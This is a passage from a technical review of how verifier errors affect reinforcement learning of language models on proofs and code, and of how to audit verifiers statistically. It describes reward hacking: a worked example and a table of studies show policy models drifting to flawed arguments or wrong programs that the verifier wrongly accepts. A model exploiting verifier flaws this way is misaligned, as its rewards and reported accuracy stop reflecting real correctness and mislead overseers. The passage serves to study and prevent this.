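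$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the spread of the rewards. When *J* is positive, the share of wrong outputs shrinks, and verifier errors only slow this down. When *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and when it is negative, the model gets worse. The team's experiments with a small model on Python programming tasks reproduced this boundary at zero.

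By this measure, even lenient verifiers are usable. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' tests, but its *J* is still 0.34. But wrong acceptances seem to do more harm than wrong rejections. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Rad and colleagues' model scored 20.8 when the verifier made no errors. When *J* was 0.3, the model scored 16.0 if most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 if most were wrong acceptances.

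A verifier's errors are rarely random. Suppose a policy model uses a sound argument 30% of the time, one particular flawed argument 5% of the time, and other flawed arguments 65% of the time. The verifier accepts 85% of the sound arguments, every use of the particular flawed argument, and none of the other flawed arguments. At the start, its TPR is 85%, its TNR is 93% and *J* is 0.78, which looks excellent. The table applies a standard equation for competition between types, in which the share of each type of argument grows according to how far its reward exceeds the average. The time units are arbitrary.

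| Time | Sound argument | Flawed argument the verifier accepts | Other flawed arguments | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 72% | 26% | 2% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 57% | 43% | under 1% | 0.91 |
| 20 | 23% | 77% | under 1% | 0.97 |
| 30 | 6% | 94% | under 1% | 0.99 |

At first, the policy model really improves. Then it shifts to the flawed argument because the verifier accepts it slightly more often than the sound one, while the average reward keeps rising. GRPO's rescaling of rewards would change how fast this happens. The shift happens only if the policy model already uses the flawed argument occasionally, since reinforcement learning can't reward something the model never writes.

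*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested deliberately planted verifier errors on a simple task. Depending on the pattern of errors, the policy model learned more slowly, stopped improving or collapsed. Neither the overall error rate nor *J* was a good predictor of which would happen. The studies reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* show how much the results vary:

| Error in the reward | Effect on the policy model |
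|---|---|
| Rewards reversed for a random 40% of questions | MATH score of 72.0 instead of 75.9 |
| Unit tests that pass some wrong programs | Training reward up by 8.4 points, accuracy on new tasks almost unchanged |
| All reference answers replaced by the model's own typical mistakes | Average mathematics score down by 9.8 points |
| A process verifier's score used as the reward | Grade-school mathematics accuracy down from 71.1% to 31.2% |
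| A planted error that the policy model could easily trigger | Accuracy of 0.6% instead of 85.6% |

These studies used different models and tasks, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. Even random errors can be dangerous for some models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed for 30% of the questions, although *J* was still 0.4. The review's main conclusion is that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy model can find and reproduce the error.

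The errors that a policy model is most likely to exploit are those the verifier makes every time, and these are the hardest to find with uncertainty sampling, which looks for disagreement between the verifier's runs. Errors that the verifier makes only some of the time are easier to find this way but less likely to be exploited. In one of the planted-error experiments, the policy model didn't exploit an error that the verifier made only half the time, because the reward was too unreliable. The same would happen in the example above if the verifier accepted the flawed argument in half of its runs, since the sound argument would get a higher average reward.

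### Whether labels on uncertain cases help elsewhere

The argument for uncertainty sampling is stronger if what a verifier learns from uncertain cases carries over to others. An expert's label on one subtle sign error may teach it to check signs everywhere, including in solutions it used to accept with high confidence. *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* cites earlier experiments in which training on a chosen subset sometimes worked better than training on all the data.

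Rajput and colleagues' simulation also supports this argument. For each percentage point of detected error the loop removed, undetected error fell by about 0.83 points, even though the student received no new labels from the blind region. The team warns that its simple student generalises easily. A language model might transfer less or more, and the team's experiments with real models can't show which.

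OPV provides some evidence from a real verifier. It outperformed its starting model on ProcessBench, whose problems and solutions came from outside its pool. It also improved the choice of answers on the 2025 AIME when it was given the policy models' own summaries, which are shorter than the rewritten solutions it had trained on. But a fifth of each batch of labels came from confident cases, so these gains can't be attributed to the uncertain cases alone.

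The transfer was also not entirely helpful. On the part of ProcessBench that comes from olympiad problems, without reference answers, the published scores imply the following rates:

| Verifier | Valid solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Rough F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 97.3% | about 93% | 92.2 |
| OPV | 87.8% | about 99% | 92.2 |

OPV caught most of the flawed solutions that its starting model had missed, but it wrongly rejected more than four times as many valid ones. These two effects cancelled out in the F1 score, even though the labels had changed how OPV judged solutions from outside the pool.

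Transfer probably depends on what the labelled and unlabelled cases have in common. A verifier that learns to check each use of a theorem's conditions can do the same for theorems no expert has labelled. But in Dasgupta's example, the labels in group C contain no information about group B, so refining the threshold within group C keeps it in the wrong place.

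## Checking the cases the verifier is sure about

Uncertainty sampling rarely sends experts the cases on which the verifier's runs agree, so a team has to look for confident errors separately. The simplest method is to have experts label a random sample of the confident cases and compare their labels with the verifier's verdicts.

### How many cases to read

Suppose experts read 300 randomly chosen confident cases and find no wrong verdict. If the verifier were wrong on 1% of all confident cases, they would see this result only 4.9% of the time, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, when experts find no wrong verdict, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases read.

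A low overall error rate can hide a small group of cases that the verifier nearly always gets wrong. If the group makes up 2% of the confident cases, there is a 13% chance that a random sample of 100 will include none of these cases, since 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

| Cases read | Error rate if experts find no errors (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a 2% group | Chance of missing a 0.5% group |
|---|---|---|---|
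| 30 | below 9.5% | 55% | 86% |
| 100 | below 3.0% | 13% | 61% |
| 300 | below 1.0% | 0.2% | 22% |
| 1,000 | below 0.3% | under 0.1% | 0.7% |

Even a sample that includes the group may not expose the problem. If the verifier is wrong on a tenth of the cases in the 2% group, these errors make up 0.2% of the confident cases, and a sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none of them.

The experts should not know the verifier's verdict or which cases belong to the audit. The team should score the verifier on the audit before adding the new labels to the training data. Once the verifier has been trained on those cases, they no longer give a fair measure of its accuracy, so the next round needs a fresh sample. The random fifth of each OPV batch could serve as such an audit, but Wu and colleagues do not report how many errors it revealed among the verdicts the verifier was confident about.

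### Weighting the labels

A team that labels mostly uncertain cases can't read the verifier's error rate straight off its labels. In this invented example, the verifier is uncertain about a tenth of a pool of 100,000 cases, and that tenth gets four-fifths of the labels:

| | Uncertain cases | Confident cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the pool | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Cases labelled | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
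| Wrong verdicts among the labelled cases | 1,200 (30%) | 20 (2%) | 1,220 (24.4%) |
| Estimated wrong verdicts in the pool | 3,000 | 1,800 | 4,800 (4.8%) |

The raw rate of 24.4% is five times too high. The correct estimate weights each group's error rate by its share of the pool:

$$0.1 \times 30\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 4.8\%$$

The verifier is right on 98% of the cases it is confident about, but those cases also contain 1,800 of its 4,800 errors. Labeling only the uncertain cases would therefore miss 37.5% of its mistakes.

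Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that this kind of estimate is valid even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because confidence only sorts the cases into groups and each group's accuracy is estimated from a random sample. They tested the method on GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice exam questions. They had the full answer key, so they could simulate thousands of audits and compare each estimate with the true accuracy of 80.5%. With 200 labels split equally among the confidence groups, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points. Splitting the labels in proportion to group size reduced this to 2.46 points, because the equal split had used many labels on small groups that hardly affected overall accuracy.

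In the invented example, the 4.8% estimate has a standard error of about 0.40 points, nearly all of it from the confident group. Moving 2,700 labels from the uncertain group to the confident one would reduce the standard error to 0.23 points. But the verifier would probably learn less from those labels, so the best split for measuring it isn't the best one for training it. A reasonable compromise is to decide how precise the estimate has to be, reserve enough labels for that, and use the rest for training.

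The weighting works only if the labelled cases are a random sample of their group. If the team took the 4,000 least consistent of the 10,000 uncertain cases, the 30% error rate describes only those 4,000. The team should treat them as a separate group with a weight of 4% and also sample the other 6,000. Weighting cannot correct for a group that had no chance of selection, such as cases too consistent for the uncertain share of a batch but not consistent enough for the random share.

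The results should include a separate count of the cases on which the experts can't agree, because dropping those cases would hide uncertainty about the error rate. If 20 of the 1,000 audited cases are clear errors and another 50 end in dispute, the error rate in the confident group could be anywhere from 2% to 7%.

### Mistakes in the audit itself

When true errors are rare, expert mistakes can distort an audit badly. If the verifier is wrong on 2% of confident cases and experts wrongly overturn 1% of its correct verdicts, the audit shows an error rate of about 3%.

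Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reviewed cases in which a verifier rejected an olympiad solution that human graders had marked fully correct. In the 20 cases they examined for GPT-5, 9 solutions contained a critical error that the graders had missed, 9 contained a minor flaw, and 2 were rejected on unfounded objections. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of the 20 objections were unfounded. When a strong verifier appears to be wrong, it is therefore worth having an expert reread the solution, which takes little time overall because there are few such cases.

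Rereading only the disagreements can make a verifier look better than it is, since an error that both the expert and the verifier missed stays hidden. A second expert should also read a random sample of the cases where the first expert and the verifier agree.

Having another model do the audit is cheaper, but correcting for its mistakes is difficult. If the auditing model flags a known share of wrong verdicts (the hit rate) and a known share of right ones (the false-flag rate), then

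$$\text{error rate}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false-flag rate}}{\text{hit rate}-\text{false-flag rate}}$$

Suppose the true error rate is 2%, the hit rate is 70% and the false-flag rate is 10%. The model flags 11.2% of cases, and the formula gives the correct 2%. But if the team thinks the false-flag rate is 9%, the formula gives 3.6%, and at 11% it gives 0.3%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation, where false flags account for most of the error when violations are rare. It recommends measuring the model's hit and false-flag rates on a random sample drawn and weighted like the main one, because examples chosen for convenience can give the wrong rates.

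Measuring those rates requires expert labels, which can cancel out the labels saved. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairs of a model under test and a judging model on the text exam. Even with unlimited free judgements, the judging model reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a plain random audit.

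Small random samples are noisy. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the noise by drawing 20 random subsets and measuring how closely the judge agrees with other models on each. Experts then label the subset whose agreement is closest to that of the whole pool. This cut the number of human labels needed to estimate a judge's correlation with human ratings by 32.5%. The method seems less suitable for finding confident errors, because a subset can have the same level of agreement between models as the pool and still be unrepresentative of the errors the models share.

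### Auditing one kind of case at a time

Yang and colleagues used an audit to decide which of their automatic labels to trust. They kept only proofs on which three models all agreed, then had people check samples from 30 groups of these proofs, called slices. One slice consisted of Putnam proofs in which DeepSeek-R1 had filled in missing steps.

Each slice went through three rounds of human checking. The sample grew from round to round, and so did the required agreement between people and models:

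| Round | Share of the slice checked so far | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.5% | 75% |
| 2 | about 1% | 80% |
| 3 | about 2.5% | 90% |

The team rejected a slice as soon as it failed a round, which saved further checking. They accepted 18 of the 30 slices, with an average agreement of 94.3%.

In the 12 rejected slices, people agreed with the models' unanimous verdicts on only 50% to 87% of the proofs they compared. The worst slice contained olympiad proofs in which DeepSeek-V3.1 had filled in missing steps. People checked 14 proofs there that the models had unanimously rejected, and agreed with only 6 of the rejections. An average over all 30 slices would have hidden the low agreement in these slices.

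The team aimed to check at least 30 proofs per slice, which is enough to catch very bad slices but not mediocre ones. If a slice's true agreement is 80%, a sample of 30 still has a 12% chance of reaching the final pass mark of 90%. The 94.3% is probably slightly too high, because the team calculated it from the same samples it used to choose the slices.

The pass mark covered valid and invalid labels together, which let some untested labels through. In one slice, GPT-5-mini had rewritten correct olympiad proofs in its own words. People agreed with the models on all 21 accepted proofs they checked, but disagreed on the only rejected proof they checked. The slice passed with 95% agreement and added 75 "invalid" labels to the training set, with no evidence that any of them was right. Separate pass marks for acceptances and rejections would prevent this.

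Training only on proofs where the models agree is the opposite of uncertainty sampling, because it leaves out the disputed proofs. Yang and colleagues' verifiers still improved on a test set that includes disputed proofs, so some of what the verifiers learned may carry over to them. But the team does not report accuracy on the disputed proofs separately.

### Test sets that don't represent ordinary cases

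Selection can also bias the test set. For their 888-proof benchmark, Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which Intern-S2-Preview-35B gave varying verdicts. This makes the benchmark hard, but its scores don't measure accuracy in ordinary use. If nine cases in ten are easy, and a verifier is right on 95% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones, its overall accuracy is 91.5%. It would score 60% on a test of only hard cases.

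The same filter can also make a verifier look more accurate than it is. If Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepts every proof of some problem and one of those proofs is flawed, the filter removes the problem, so the benchmark leaves out a confident error. We can therefore learn little from the benchmark about the flaws that model confidently misses.

Filtering by one model's uncertainty may also put that model at a disadvantage. Intern-S2-Preview-35B had the lowest balanced F1 of the 11 models when the team graded explanations as well as verdicts. It was also one of the weakest at writing proofs, so the filter may not be the main reason for its low score. A fairer comparison would use a random sample of proofs or filter them by the combined uncertainty of several models.

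A different sampling problem affects Wu and colleagues' check of a public dataset, in which experts read 50 of OPV's 53,700 flagged solutions and agreed with 44 of the flags (88%). With a sample this small, the true share of valid flags could be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. More importantly, it measures only how often a flag is a false alarm. Wu and colleagues do not report having experts read any of the 620,300 solutions that OPV left unflagged, so the number of missed errors is unknown. It could make a large difference:

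| Flawed share of the unflagged solutions | Errors missed | Share of all flawed solutions that OPV caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,200 | 88% |
| 5% | 31,000 | 60% |
| 10% | 62,000 | 43% |

Having experts read a few hundred more solutions would narrow this down considerably. If they read 300 random unflagged solutions and found no errors, the first row would be close to the worst case.

Lawyers use the same check when software searches for documents relevant to a lawsuit. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of the documents the search discarded and count how many are relevant. Mondaq's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a case where a court found such a test reasonable and proportional. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate the share of relevant documents found, and recommends sampling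 the reviewed documents too. For a verifier, that means auditing both its acceptances and its rejections.

### Stricter rules and different verifiers

Audits measure confident errors, but a team may also want to prevent them. One inexpensive option is to run the verifier several times and accept a solution only if every run accepts it. Huang and colleagues call this pessimistic verification. In their tests, majority voting hardly helped, because often only a minority of runs notice a subtle flaw.

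When Kong and colleagues applied the rule with eight runs, the TNR on their 94 held-out proofs rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the TPR fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. This is a good result for a change that needs no new labels, but the test is small, and the gain in TNR amounts to about four proofs.

If the verifier's wrong rejections had been independent from run to run, barely one valid proof in five would have passed all eight runs. But TPR dropped only slightly, so nearly all the valid proofs that failed the stricter rule must already have been failing most individual runs. The verifier's wrong rejections were therefore mostly confident errors, like its wrong acceptances, and repeating the check can't correct either kind.

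Changing what the verifier reads may help more than repeating the same check. Huang and colleagues had the verifier check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, stopping as soon as it found an error. On 1,000 olympiad solutions, this raised GPT-5-mini's TNR from about 66% to 82% and lowered its TPR from 92% to 85%. The method also did better than plain repetition with the same amount of computation. The verifier may catch a flaw in a few lines that it would miss in a long proof, but narrowing the focus won't help if it lacks the relevant knowledge, such as a condition that a theorem requires.

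A verifier with different weaknesses might catch that kind of error. Rajput and colleagues compared extra verifiers with random audits in their simulation, where a student model retrains on the answers a partly blind verifier rejects.

| Remedy | Delivered error rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| One verifier, no audits | 0.25 |
| One verifier, with random audits of 40% of items | 0.22 |
| Four verifiers with independent blind regions, any of which can reject | 0.14 |

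The audits look weak here partly because the simulation uses their labels to retrain the student but not the verifier. Even a student trained on corrections for every item was still wrong on about 25% of new points. The verifier would still accept everything in its blind region, which covers 70% of the points, so at least 17% of answers would be accepted errors if mistakes were spread evenly. In a project like OPV, audit labels retrain the verifier itself and could shrink the blind region.

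The result for four verifiers is probably too optimistic, since real models tend to make the same errors. Rajput and colleagues caution that these figures depend on the design of the simulation and won't carry over to other settings. They also suggest auditing the cases on which the verifier is least certain, but this is uncertainty sampling again and would miss the errors that the verifier confidently accepts.

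A second model is more useful for choosing which cases experts should read. Take the 90,000 confident cases from the earlier example, 1,800 of them wrong, and suppose that a different model gives a different verdict on half of the wrong cases and 5% of the right ones. The two models would then disagree on 5,310 cases, about 17% of them real errors. Experts who read 1,000 of these would find around 170 errors, compared with 20 in a random 1,000 of the confident cases. The other 900 errors would be among the cases where the models agree, so the team would still need to audit a random sample of those. The verifier would get many more corrections to train on, and the weighted estimate would stay valid as long as the team treated the disagreements and agreements as separate groups.

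### What to record each round

Rajput and colleagues recommend a small, regular sample with labels from outside the system, because in their tests the verifier's own error estimate stayed flat while the true rate changed. For a project that retrains a verifier, a useful record would include:

- the number of cases in each confidence group, split into acceptances and rejections, with the number that experts read and how the team chose them;
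- the wrong verdicts and unresolved disputes in each group;
- the weighted TPR, TNR and overall error rate, with their margins of error;
- the same counts for each problem source, topic and policy model, including the number of cases behind each figure;
- the verifier's acceptance rate and average consistency score, next to the expert-based error rates;
- the new verifier's verdicts on a held-back set of confident errors from earlier rounds;
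- the verifier version, the number of runs per case and the sampling settings.
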